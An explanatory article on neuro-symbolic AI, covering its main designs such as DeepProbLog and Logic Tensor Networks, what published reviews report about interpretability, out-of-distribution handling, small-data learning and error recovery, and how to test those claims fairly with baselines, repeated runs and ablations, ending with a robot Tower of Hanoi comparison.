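# Interpretability, out-of-distribution handling, small-data learning and error recovery in neuro-symbolic systems: why they are expected and how to test for them

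## What neuro-symbolic systems are and which four properties are expected of them

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines artificial neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence* (Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) defines neural approaches as those that use artificial neural networks, including deep learning. It defines symbolic approaches as those that express knowledge in a formal language, most often a logic, and use algorithms to manipulate expressions in that language.

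Knowledge written as a symbolic rule is easier for a person to inspect and correct than knowledge learned by a neural network. For example, the rule that every square is a rectangle can be written in logic as square(x) → rectangle(x). Anyone who knows the notation can read the rule, check it, or delete it if it is wrong, and a program can apply it to a square it has never encountered. A neural network trained on pictures may come to behave as if it contained the same rule, outputting "rectangle" wherever "square" would also be right. But the regularity is spread across the strengths of thousands or millions of connections between artificial neurons. Each strength is a number called a weight, and no single weight stands for the rule. The example comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Sarker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which notes that a human observer cannot readily recognise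 what such a pattern represents.

Neural networks can learn from raw data such as pixels and tolerate errors in that data, but they cannot readily use knowledge that experts have written down, and it is hard to follow how they arrive at an output. Symbolic systems use expert knowledge directly, and a person can inspect their steps, but a few faulty facts can make them fail and they are far harder to train. Hitzler and colleagues give these complementary strengths as one of the two usual reasons for combining the approaches. The other is the question in cognitive science of how explicit reasoning can arise from a brain.

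### A concept extractor and an inference layer

In a common design, a neural network called the concept extractor maps the raw input to concepts, which are named symbols such as "red light" or "digit 4". An inference layer then derives the output from the concepts using prior knowledge, which consists of rules that the developers supply so that the system does not have to learn them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a car that must either drive on or stop. From a dashcam image, the extractor might compute a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The rules require the car to stop if a pedestrian or a red light is in view, so the likely output is "stop". The extractor is needed because traffic rules are about lights and pedestrians, and nobody can write them as rules about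 pixels.

Developers can train such a system with label supervision or concept supervision. In label supervision, each training example is annotated only with the correct final output, here "stop" or "go". In concept supervision, the examples are also annotated with the concepts, such as whether an image contains a red light or a pedestrian. Annotating concepts is expensive, so developers usually use only labels. Training then only requires the system to use the concepts in some way that produces the right labels, so its "red light" concept may or may not represent red lights.

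MNIST addition is the field's standard toy problem. The input is two images of handwritten digits from the public MNIST collection, say a 3 and a 5, and the label is their sum, 8. The training examples don't label the individual digits, so the network has to learn to recognize them from the sums. In *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), the concepts are the two digits, the prior knowledge is that the label equals their sum, and the extractor is a network that sorts a single image into ten classes. An ordinary network without the rule has to sort pairs of images into 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, which can come from 100 different pairs of digits.

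Other neuro-symbolic systems are built quite differently. A classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which Sarker and colleagues apply to the literature, includes game programs such as AlphaGo, where a symbolic problem solver calls a neural network as a subroutine. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) includes language models that work with solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers. It is still easiest to see what the rules contribute in the two-part design, because the network and the rules connect at one visible point, the concepts.

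### From digit probabilities to the probability of a sum

A concept extractor seldom settles on one answer. It computes a probability for each digit, and the inference layer has to turn these into a probability for each sum. Probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems do this by adding up all the ways in which a label could come about:

P(y | x) = (1/Z) · Σ P(c | x), where the sum runs over every c that fits y under the rules.

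Here x is the input, y is a label, and c is a complete assignment of values to the concepts, such as "first digit 0, second digit 1". The network supplies P(c | x). Z is a scaling constant that makes the probabilities of all labels sum to 1. In MNIST addition, every pair of digits has exactly one sum, so Z equals 1.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, give numbers for a small case. One image shows a 0 and the other a 1. For the first image the network computes 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1"; for the second, 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". The rest of the probability goes to higher digits, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. Only two assignments yield that sum, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The network treats the images separately, so the probability of an assignment is the product of its two digit probabilities:

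- (0, 1): 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- (1, 0): 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The probability of the label 1 is therefore 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

The same arithmetic explains how a network can learn digits from sums alone. Suppose the training label is 1, so training adjusts the network to raise the 0.50. Adding probability to "the first image is a 0" raises it by 0.6 times the amount added, because that probability is multiplied by the 0.6 for a 1 in the second image. For "the first image is a 1", the factor is only 0.2. For the second image, the factors are 0.8 for "1" and 0.1 for "0". Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in small steps, therefore pushes the network towards reading the images as 0 and 1, even though neither image is labelled, because the network already leaned that way. If it had leaned towards 1 and 0, training on this pair would have pushed it further in that direction,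 and only other training pairs could have corrected the mistake.

With two digits, the calculation for a sum covers at most 100 assignments. Each further image multiplies that number by ten, so the calculation soon becomes impractical with many concepts. Practical systems first compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the same result, usually with much less work. According to Manhaeve and colleagues, preparing the circuit for one example took an average of 0.01 seconds in MNIST addition and 1.3 seconds in a simplified poker game. Storing the circuits saves time because MNIST addition needs only 19 of them, one for each sum. Marra and colleagues point out, however, that in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the rules.

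### Four designs and what each does with the rules

Marconato and colleagues compare four well-studied designs, which differ above all in the moment at which the rules act.

DeepProbLog still applies its rules at prediction time. This programming language extends ProbLog, in which facts carry probabilities, by letting a neural network supply those probabilities. The program for MNIST addition has two lines. One declares the digit network, and the other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits. To compute the probability that two images add up to 1, the software first selects the relevant facts and rules, which removes the digits 2 to 9. It then feeds the images to the network, rewrites the remaining program as a logical formula, compiles the formula into a circuit and evaluates it. A label that the rules exclude, such as a sum of 19, gets a probability of exactly zero for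 every input.

The semantic loss applies the rules during training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a penalty proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. Developers multiply the penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary training error. For the image pair above with the label 1, the probability is 0.50 and the penalty is about 0.69. If the probability rose to 0.99, the penalty would fall to 0.01. In the version for two-part tasks, the network outputs both the digits and the sum, and the penalty trains it to make them agree. After training, the network predicts without the rules.

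Xu and colleagues measured how much such a penalty helps on two tasks with demanding rules. In the first, the network had to mark the shortest path through a four-by-four grid of points with some connections missing. Adding the penalty raised the share of test cases in which the output formed a valid path from 7% to 70%. In the second, the network had to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi, and the penalty raised the share of outputs that were rankings at all from 3% to 55%. Both gains are large, but 30% of outputs on the grid task still broke the rule.

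Logic Tensor Networks soften the rules themselves. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, replace true and false by degrees of truth between 0 and 1, as fuzzy logic does, and replace the logical connectives by arithmetic. If a and b are two degrees of truth, their preferred setting is:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- if a then b: 1 − a + ab

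In the driving example, "red light or pedestrian" comes to 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. If the training label is "stop", the rule "if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop" holds to degree 1, and the example leads to no change. If the label is "go", the rule holds only to degree 0.08, and training lowers the values for red light (0.9) and pedestrian (0.2). Training looks for the weights that best satisfy all the rules together. A rule about all objects of some kind is scored with a smoothed minimum, so its score is close to that of its worst cases. At prediction time, the system takes the most probable concepts and selects the label that best satisfies the rules.

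Degrees of truth differ from probabilities, however. Combining the two ways of reaching a sum of 1 with the fuzzy "or" gives 0.48 + 0.02 − 0.0096, or 0.4904, while the probabilistic formula gives 0.50. The fuzzy formula subtracts an overlap that cannot occur, since the images cannot show "0, 1" and "1, 0" at the same time. The degree of truth also depends on wording, so "red light and red light" has a degree of 0.81 when "red light" has 0.9, although the two mean the same. Marconato and colleagues count it as a drawback of fuzzy translations that logically equivalent rules can train a network differently.

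Abductive learning applies the rules backwards, from the label to the concepts. In the loop that *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes, the network predicts the concepts, and a reasoning module checks whether they yield the correct label under the rules. If they do not, the module lists every assignment that would and selects the one most consistent with the network's prediction. This becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as if a person had annotated the concepts. Suppose the network reads two images as 3 and 3, but the label, which is their sum, is 5. Six pairs of digits add up to 5. Two of them, (2, 3) and (3, 2), change only one digit, and the module uses the network's probabilities to choose between them.

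Only one of the six pairs can be right, so selecting a wrong one trains the network on a false concept. This problem can extend to the whole training set. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) notes that several complete sets of concept labels may fit all the observed outcomes, and that training can entrench a wrong set. However, the rules don't need to be in a form that gradient descent can handle. Any reasoning program works if it can search for assignments that fit the label. To make a prediction, the trained system extracts the concepts and then applies the rules forwards.

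Of the four, DeepProbLog and abductive learning guarantee that outputs obey the rules, because both derive every prediction through them. The semantic loss does not guarantee this, since a network could reach zero penalty in training and still break the rules on new inputs. Logic Tensor Networks use the rules at prediction time, but Marconato and colleagues warn that their outputs can be inconsistent if the most probable concepts already violate the rules. Marra and colleagues make the same distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it.

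Even the stronger guarantee covers only the step from concepts to output. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8 and the other image shows a 5, DeepProbLog may well output 13, which follows the rules of arithmetic but is the wrong sum for the two images.

### The four expected properties

People hope these systems will do more than obey rules. Sarker and colleagues looked for four further benefits in their review of 43 conference papers, and defined each in one short, fairly carefully worded sentence.

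Interpretability is present if "the fact that the system is neuro-symbolic is instrumental to enhanced interpretability" of its behaviour or outputs, for example because a person finds its decisions more transparent. People expect it because users can inspect the system's concepts and rules. If the system outputs 8, for instance, a user can see that it read the images as a 3 and a 5 and added them.

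Out-of-distribution handling means that the system uses symbolic means, such as background knowledge, to extrapolate from its training data and handle situations that differ significantly from it. For example, a rule such as addition holds for all numbers, so it should still work for combinations absent from the training set.

The third definition, learning from small data, requires the neuro-symbolic design to be instrumental in making the system trainable on less data than one would expect a system without that design to need. The network does not have to learn what the rules already supply. In MNIST addition, the rules supply the arithmetic, so the network only has to learn to recognise ten digits, while an ordinary network has to learn a hundred pairs of digits.

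Finally, error recovery means using the neuro-symbolic design to recover more easily from wrong decisions or outputs. When the concepts, the rules and a known fact conflict, the conflict should reveal an error and narrow down which concept to change.

These reasons are plausible, but they do not show that any given system has the expected benefits. Sarker and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such features "are often still not met", and they found little about error recovery in the papers they read. Five years later, Marra and colleagues still present lower data needs and better generalisation as research hypotheses. They call a system interpretable by design only if its reasoning stays within bounds and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules.

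All four definitions are causal, meaning that the symbolic part of a neuro-symbolic system must produce the benefit. A system doesn't meet them if it is easy to follow simply because it is small, or if it copes with unfamiliar images because its network had already trained on millions of others. "Enhanced", "more easily" and "less data than you would expect" all imply a comparison with a system that lacks the symbolic part, usually called the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

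In their first experiments with MNIST addition, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a network that received the two images joined into one. A second baseline, which ran the same layers over each image separately but still had no rule for addition, learned faster than the first and ended up more accurate, though DeepProbLog did better than both. So part of DeepProbLog's lead over the first network came from processing the images separately. The baseline in their extended paper also processes the images in parallel. With 300 training pairs, DeepProbLog reached 67% accuracy and this baseline 24%. That gap is much better evidence that the rule helps, although DeepProbLog's results at that size varied widely, with a spread of 25 percentage points around the average.

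## What published reviews report about the four properties

Several literature reviews have examined how often neuro-symbolic systems have the properties people expect of them. Developers report interpretability most often and error recovery least often. But these findings come almost entirely from developers' descriptions of their own systems, so they are better evidence of what researchers claim than of what the systems can do.

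### Four properties in 43 papers

Sarker and colleagues searched the proceedings of five leading AI conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI, IJCAI and ICLR) from 2011 to 2020. They read each candidate paper's abstract, and sometimes its introduction, to decide whether the work was neuro-symbolic. That left 43 papers, 40 of them from 2017 or later. They credited 25 of the 43 with interpretability, 8 with out-of-distribution handling, 7 with small-data learning and 2 with error recovery.

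A paper could appear on more than one of these lists. No paper appears on all four, and 15 of the 43 appear on none.

Sarker and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They found many of the classification decisions unclear and "usually went with the authors' own positioning, if there was one". Most of the 25 papers they credited with interpretability are therefore ones whose authors presented their system as interpretable. Even with this generous method, Sarker and colleagues concluded that such features are "often still not met".

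Their count is most informative about error recovery. Authors have every reason to report a benefit, so if only two papers in ten years of conferences were listed for error recovery, few people at those conferences can have been working on it. The count doesn't show whether the other 41 systems could recover from errors, because their developers may never have checked.

### From 21,462 search results to 59 studies

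In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) reviewed systems that take text as input. They searched three years of journal articles and conference papers for broad combinations of neural and symbolic keywords and got 21,462 results. They kept the 1,902 from highly ranked publishers, then cut these to 181 after a quick reading of the full texts and to 59 after a close reading.

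Before that quick reading, two researchers independently screened a sample of the 1,902 papers, and the team measured how well they agreed. It used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two screeners reached a kappa of 0.33, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if chance alone would make them agree on half of the papers, a kappa of 0.33 would mean that they agreed on about two thirds. Hamilton and colleagues explain that abstracts often did not make clear whether the neural and symbolic parts were really integrated. In response, they wrote a shared glossary, had both researchers go through all 1,902 papers and settled disagreements in person.

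The final selection is therefore more reliable than a score of 0.33 indicates. But the low score does mean that two people who know the field can disagree about which papers belong to it, and another team might well have selected a different 59 papers.

Hamilton and colleagues recorded which of five goals each study reported meeting. The number of goals reported as met, from 0 to 5, is the study's "promise score". Three of the goals correspond to properties that Sarker and colleagues counted. The other two are reasoning and transferability (performing similarly well in a new subject area). Error recovery is not one of the five goals.

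| Property | Sarker and colleagues, 43 papers | Hamilton and colleagues, 59 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 (58%) | 20 (34%) |
| Out-of-distribution handling | 8 (19%) | 15 (25%) |
| Small-data learning | 7 (16%) | 15 (25%) |
| Error recovery | 2 (5%) | not counted |

Reasoning was the most common goal, with 34 studies, and transferability the least common, with 12. Together, the 59 studies met 96 of 295 possible goals, about a third, and 12 of the studies met none.

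Only one study met all five criteria. Its system, SLATE, acts in text-based environments, learns readable rules for when to use the commands "go" and "take", and outperformed the best earlier approaches. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a narrow task with two kinds of action, and the five marks are based on what the developers reported.

Hamilton and colleagues answer the question in their title with "we are not there yet". They had expected systems to achieve the other goals through reasoning, but did not find this in the studies. Many systems credited with reasoning had no other reported benefit.

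### Whether some designs meet more goals

Hamilton and colleagues also compared four kinds of architecture. For each, they divided the number of goals that the studies reported meeting by the number they could have met:

- Sequential, 21.6%: the system converts words or other symbols into lists of numbers, and a neural network does all the processing.
- Compiled, 29.5%: developers build the rules into the network or into its training penalty, as with the semantic loss.
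- Cooperative, 40%: a neural network and a symbolic reasoner work on different parts of the task and exchange results.
- Nested, 45%: a symbolic program is in charge and calls neural networks for particular decisions.

These figures are weak evidence that a system benefits more when its symbolic part has more to do, because the nested group contains only four studies. Those studies met 9 of 20 possible goals, and with one fewer they would have met the same share as the cooperative group. The figure for sequential systems is also slightly uncertain, since the text of the review gives 26 of 115 goals, or 22.6%.

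The ranking also depends on the measure. The seven studies that met four or five goals are all cooperative or compiled. The review's abstract describes compiled systems as satisfying the most goals, although they rank third by share. Hamilton and colleagues do not think they have enough results for definite conclusions.

The review also compared explicit and implicit reasoning. In explicit reasoning, the system applies rules or logic during or after training. In implicit reasoning, the symbolic knowledge has already been converted into numbers that the network works with, and nobody can recover the original rules from those numbers. Studies with explicit reasoning met 51 of 135 possible goals (37.8%), and studies with implicit reasoning met 53 of 180 (29.4%). Four studies used both.

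That is 1.9 goals per study against 1.5, a difference of 0.4. Reasoning is also one of the five goals, so authors who build explicit rules into a system may be more likely to claim it. The two groups also differ on interpretability, which 48% of the studies with explicit reasoning mention. This fits the argument that people can understand rules more easily when the system keeps them in readable form, but mentioning interpretability is weak evidence that anyone did understand them.

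### Reviews since then

Interpretability has received the most attention in later reviews. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched conference papers from 2021 and 2022 for work on several aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, privacy and safety. All but two of the 54 papers they selected were about interpretability.

Michel--Delétie and Sarker included only papers in which trustworthiness was a central motivation, so their result does not mean that 96% of all neuro-symbolic systems are interpretable. They also left out papers mainly about robustness, the ability to work on inputs that deviate from the training data, so their review can't show how common out-of-distribution handling is. The review does suggest that researchers who want to use symbols to make AI more trustworthy have mostly wanted to make it easier to understand.

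Michel--Delétie and Sarker also recorded how the systems produce explanations. They set aside 16 papers on learning rules and classified 34 others. In 24 of these, the explanation was part of the decision process. In eight, a separate method produced it during or after the decision, and two were ambiguous. An explanation produced separately may not give the real reasons for an output, and could hide a flaw in them. Michel--Delétie and Sarker found that authors seldom checked whether their explanations were consistent with how the system reached its decisions.

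The largest recent review is Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. It covers 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, that use symbols to explain or constrain deep neural networks. The authors sort them by when the symbols come in:

- 79 studies extract rules or other symbolic descriptions from a network after training.
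- 71 inject symbolic knowledge during training.
- 123 are hybrids, in which symbolic reasoning is part of how the system computes its output.

Between 2020–2022 and 2023 to mid-2025, injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrids from 46 to 69, while extraction studies stayed level, at 37 and 35. Researchers increasingly try to build systems that are understandable from the start, so the arguments behind the four properties could hold for more systems. The exact shares deserve some caution because the final set is not a random sample of the field. An algorithm first picked 535 of 3,749 reports, partly for being unlike one another.

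Stan and colleagues are more reserved about the benefits themselves. They write that hybrids "report gains in sample efficiency", or small-data learning, and offer reasoning that people can trace. They also find that evaluation methods vary widely and that studies with human participants are scarce. Hybrids often match neural networks on artificial tasks that require combining familiar elements, while keeping their reasoning visible, but some still lose a few points of accuracy on less controlled real-world data.

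Other recent surveys do not supply the missing measurements. *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (2025) rates whole families of systems instead of counting papers. It gives a high rating for data efficiency to a family of systems that take symbols as input, process them entirely in a neural network and produce symbols as output. Hamilton and colleagues call essentially the same design sequential, and only three of the roughly two dozen sequential studies they reviewed reported needing less data. Both results may be right, since a design may have potential that most of its users never test. But a high rating for a family is weak evidence that a particular system will need less data.

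In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report of a July 2025 seminar attended by 34 specialists, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues list many methods that should help with small data and explain the mechanism behind each. Rules, for instance, reduce the number of hypotheses a system has to consider. Their table doesn't include measurements of how much data the methods save. They also write that robustness and explainability remain hard to quantify, and that existing proxy measures of explainability are far from standardised.

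What reviews report about the four properties has changed less than the number of publications. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes data efficiency, generalisation and explainability as goals of the field. *A Task-Directed Survey in the Black-Box Models Era* (2026) presents data efficiency and explainability as reasons for turning to neuro-symbolic methods. It also excludes studies that rely on black-box methods, so it can't show how often neuro-symbolic systems are opaque. In November 2026, Marra and colleagues named two major unsolved problems: making symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts, and limiting the amount of symbolic computation. None of these later publications repeats the count of all four properties, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 2 in 43 for error recovery.

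### Why counting reported benefits cannot settle the question

Reviewers can disagree about which of the properties a system has. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures by translating each question into a short program and running it on the objects in the picture. Sarker and colleagues list it under interpretability and out-of-distribution handling, but not under small-data learning. Hamilton and colleagues credit it with learning from less data, quoting its developers, who trained it on 10% of the images and got results comparable to those of baselines trained on all of them.

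Similarly, Sarker and colleagues list DeepProbLog under interpretability alone, although its developers had already published the MNIST addition results in which it clearly beat a neural baseline with 300 training pairs. A system's absence from a list therefore doesn't show that it lacks the property. In Hamilton and colleagues' table, too, "no" means only that a study's authors did not report meeting a goal, and they may not have been interested in it. Hamilton and colleagues stress that their score does not judge the success of any particular study.

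Counting a system as lacking a property because its paper doesn't mention it makes the counts too low, while relying on developers' reports can make them too high. Overcounting is especially likely with interpretability, because developers can call a system interpretable without measuring anything. Michel--Delétie and Sarker observe that researchers generally assess interpretability themselves, and cite only five papers with user studies. Developers who wrote the rules and named the concepts are the least likely to find the explanations confusing.

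Even when developers measure a benefit, reviewers can rarely combine the results. Nearly all of the 59 studies that Hamilton and colleagues examined used their own datasets, and the performance measures also varied. If one system needs half the usual data to answer questions and another needs a third of the usual data to classify medical records, reviewers can't tell which design is more data-efficient, because the difference might come from the tasks or from how good the competing systems were.

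Michel--Delétie and Sarker found that some papers did not compare their system with a non-interpretable one, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy was lost by making it interpretable. Stan and colleagues note that, with some methods that inject knowledge during training, it can be unclear whether a gain came from the knowledge or from generic regularisation, meaning any adjustment that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. A meaningless extra penalty might have helped just as much. All four properties require the symbolic part to cause the benefit, so such a gain should not count towards any of them.

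These reviews also cover only published work. All 59 studies in Hamilton and colleagues' review reported performance equal to or better than the benchmarks they used. Probably some neuro-symbolic systems built in those three years did worse, and either their teams did not write up the results or journals and conferences rejected them. Sarker and colleagues estimated from typical acceptance rates that the conferences received at least five times as many neuro-symbolic papers as they accepted, or more than 200 submissions for the 43 accepted. Many of the rejected papers probably appeared elsewhere, but both reviews concentrated on prestigious outlets, where a positive result may matter most.

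Over 80% of the 59 studies did not provide source code or details of the computing environment, so outsiders would have trouble checking the published successes.

These distortions push the counts in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the true counts could be higher or lower. The 36 papers that Sarker and colleagues did not credit with small-data learning may include systems that failed a test, systems that nobody tested and systems whose good results the reviewers overlooked. The 7 in 43 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a new system will learn from little data.

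## Setting up a fair comparison

Published counts cannot show whether a given system has one of the four properties, so an evaluator has to test the system itself. The usual claim, "it is better because it is neuro-symbolic", is too vague to disprove. A testable claim specifies a task, a measure, a baseline and what will happen when the symbolic part changes. For MNIST addition, the claim could be that with 300 training pairs, a network with the addition rule will be more accurate than the same network without it, by more than the variation between training runs, and that this advantage will disappear if the rule is wrong.

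### Choosing the baseline

The same system without its symbolic part is usually the most informative baseline. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) compares two versions of a program that predicts whether a student will answer the next quiz question correctly. Both have the same architecture and training settings, but only one has symbolic rules, so the rules are the likely cause of any difference in accuracy. Some designs already contain a baseline. The robot controller in *NS-VLA* (2026) breaks an instruction into a sequence of basic actions, and if the sequence has only one step, the controller is an ordinary neural one.

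This kind of baseline can be unrealistically weak, because a network designed to work with rules may do badly without them. Anyone deciding whether to use the system should therefore also test the best available alternative. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two methods of training neuro-symbolic systems with an option that needs no training, in which a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) extracts the concepts and a symbolic program computes the answer from them. On common benchmarks, the trained systems' advantage shrank as the foundation models got larger. A concept extractor that easily beats a small network trained from scratch may therefore offer little improvement over a pretrained model.

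### Equal knowledge, tuning and pretraining

If only the neuro-symbolic system receives rules about the task, the comparison may only show that extra information helps. A neural baseline might have used the same information just as well in another form, so it should get it too, as input features, extra training examples generated from the rules, or text in a prompt.

The form in which a system receives knowledge matters a great deal. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) trained a software agent to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agent received facts such as "a key opens a door" as extra inputs, as extra reward for progress, or as a mask that disables actions that are pointless given the facts. On a measure of learning speed, where higher is faster, the agent scored 0.39 without the facts, 0.43 with them as inputs, 0.65 as rewards and 0.69 as a mask.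 Syed points out that the inputs only repeated what the agent could already see. A baseline that receives its knowledge as redundant inputs like these has little chance to benefit from it, even though its access to the knowledge is nominally equal.

Giving a language model rules as text may not help much either. In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), rules in the prompt made a language model only marginally better at predicting how an environment would change. Combining the model's scores with scores from the rules worked better. Another model, GPT-5-mini, had helped to produce the rules, so some of the gain could have come from that model's knowledge. The study therefore includes controls in which a weak model, or the same model being tested, produces the rules.

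Both sides also need equally thorough tuning and comparable pretraining. Rerunning the baselines under the same conditions is safer than copying their scores from earlier publications. *A Task-Directed Survey in the Black-Box Models Era* describes substantial inconsistencies in the results that different publications report for the same neural baselines on WN18RR, a test of predicting missing facts.

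### Repeated runs and full costs

Neural networks start training from random weights, so the same program can produce quite different results each time. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) trained a purely neural baseline on 150 datasets of handwritten digits. The baseline's median accuracy was above 98%, but some runs failed to learn the task. A single run could therefore have made it look nearly perfect or useless.

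Syed found a similar problem in a medical case study that used records of 16,912 intensive-care stays to learn treatment policies for sepsis. In a single training run, medical facts appeared to help as rewards and do harm as inputs. After five runs, the policies' estimated values were 8.87 with the facts as rewards, 8.79 with the facts as inputs and 8.83 without the facts, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.28. The apparent effects were smaller than the variation between runs. An evaluator should report the number of runs, the average, an interval and how many runs failed.

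A fair comparison should report the resources each system uses as well as its accuracy. Hamilton and colleagues quote an earlier call for "a fair comparative evaluation" that includes computational complexity and energy use. The comparison should also include training time, memory, time per prediction and the human work of writing rules or annotating concepts. These totals should include failed attempts, because a system that succeeds one time in three uses, on average, the energy of three attempts for each success.

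### Four ablations

An ablation alters one component to see what it contributed. The simplest ablation removes the rules and keeps everything else the same. If performance doesn't change, the rules contributed nothing measurable on that task. If performance falls, the rules helped, but possibly for a reason unrelated to their content, such as generic regularisation.

Replacing the rules with wrong or shuffled ones tests whether their content matters. Syed rearranged the links between facts while keeping their number the same, so "a key opens a door" might become "a key opens a wall". The score fell from 0.69 to 0.34 with the mask and from 0.65 to 0.45 with the rewards. Both were then close to the 0.39 scored without any facts, so the agent had benefited from what the facts meant. By contrast, *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023), an older study of language models, found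 that random knowledge helped as much as correct knowledge on 12 datasets.

Interpreting a shuffle test requires comparing the shuffled system with both the original and a version without rules. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that shuffling the links in a graph of biological facts cut a model's score from 0.708 to 0.537, below that of plain neural networks. The false links caused part of that drop, so the correct links helped by less than the full difference of 0.171.

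Testing with wrong rules also shows how much damage an expert's mistake can do, which can be greater when the system strictly enforces the rules. When Syed corrupted the most important facts, the agent with the mask never solved the task, because the mask blocked about 82% of its opportunities to pick up the key or open the door. The agent with rewards did about as well as it did without any facts.

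A third ablation gives the inference layer correct concept annotations instead of the extractor's output. Suppose an extractor reads 95% of digits correctly, so that it reads both digits correctly in about 90% of pairs (0.95 × 0.95). If the sums are always right when the correct digits are supplied, all the errors come from perception, and better rules would not help. If errors remain, the rules are wrong or incomplete. The baseline should get the correct concepts as well, since a plain network may quickly learn to add once it no longer has to read handwriting.

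The last ablation keeps the concepts but replaces the inference layer with a learned one. If a neural network does just as well, the benefit comes from the concepts rather than from reasoning with rules. *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science* (2026) compares an exact query program with a language model on questions about identical tables, so only the reasoning component differs. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) compares a symbolic search for plans with a vision-language model that plans directly. The symbolic search did much better in all of the study's own test environments, including the Tower of Hanoi.

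### A robot comparison: the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take at least seven moves, and four take at least 15. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a neuro-symbolic controller with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), on a version of the puzzle in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks between three platforms. A VLA is a pretrained neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

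They fine-tuned two versions of π0 on 300 demonstrations. Half were complete three-block games, and the other half began from random legal positions. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received the steps of an optimal plan one at a time, such as "Pick the blue block".

The neuro-symbolic controller was trained on 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing a block, and never on a full game. A solver inferred the rules from these moves and expressed them in a formal planning language. During a game, an object detector locates the blocks, a classical planner works out the moves, and small neural networks carry them out.

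| | π0, one command | π0, optimal plan supplied | Neuro-symbolic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success, three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success, four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

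The training figures for π0 cover its fine-tuning but not its original pretraining. Counting failed attempts widens the gap in energy used during operation, to about 23 kJ per completed three-block game for the better VLA and 0.9 kJ for the neuro-symbolic controller. On four blocks, the VLAs' measured energy use is misleadingly low because the software stopped any attempt that made no progress for 750 steps.

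Duggan and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They say they averaged over 50 attempts, although a 95% success rate would then require 47.5 successes. If 50 is about right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 22% to 48% for the VLA's three-block result and 85% to 98% for the neuro-symbolic controller's. Chance variation between attempts therefore doesn't explain the gap, but variation between training runs might explain some of it, since the study describes only one trained copy of each VLA version.

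### How much of the gap comes from planning

Another possible explanation for the three-block gap is that the controller makes individual moves more reliably, which could account for nearly all of it. If every move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, the controller would complete seven moves in 0.99⁷ = 93% of games and the VLA in 0.87⁷ = 38%, close to the reported 95% and 34%. The calculation is rough because the VLA's failures were concentrated early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to imprecise movements.

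The π0 version that was given the optimal plan completed no games, so correct planning was not enough. It was also worse at single moves than the other version, which the researchers suggest may be because its commands were more varied.

The four-block puzzle is better evidence for the planner. By the same calculation, the VLA with one command should have completed about 12% of games, but it completed none. Both VLAs appeared to repeat the movements of the three-block game, which starts by moving the top block to a platform that is wrong for four blocks. The neuro-symbolic controller made a new plan and completed 78% of games.

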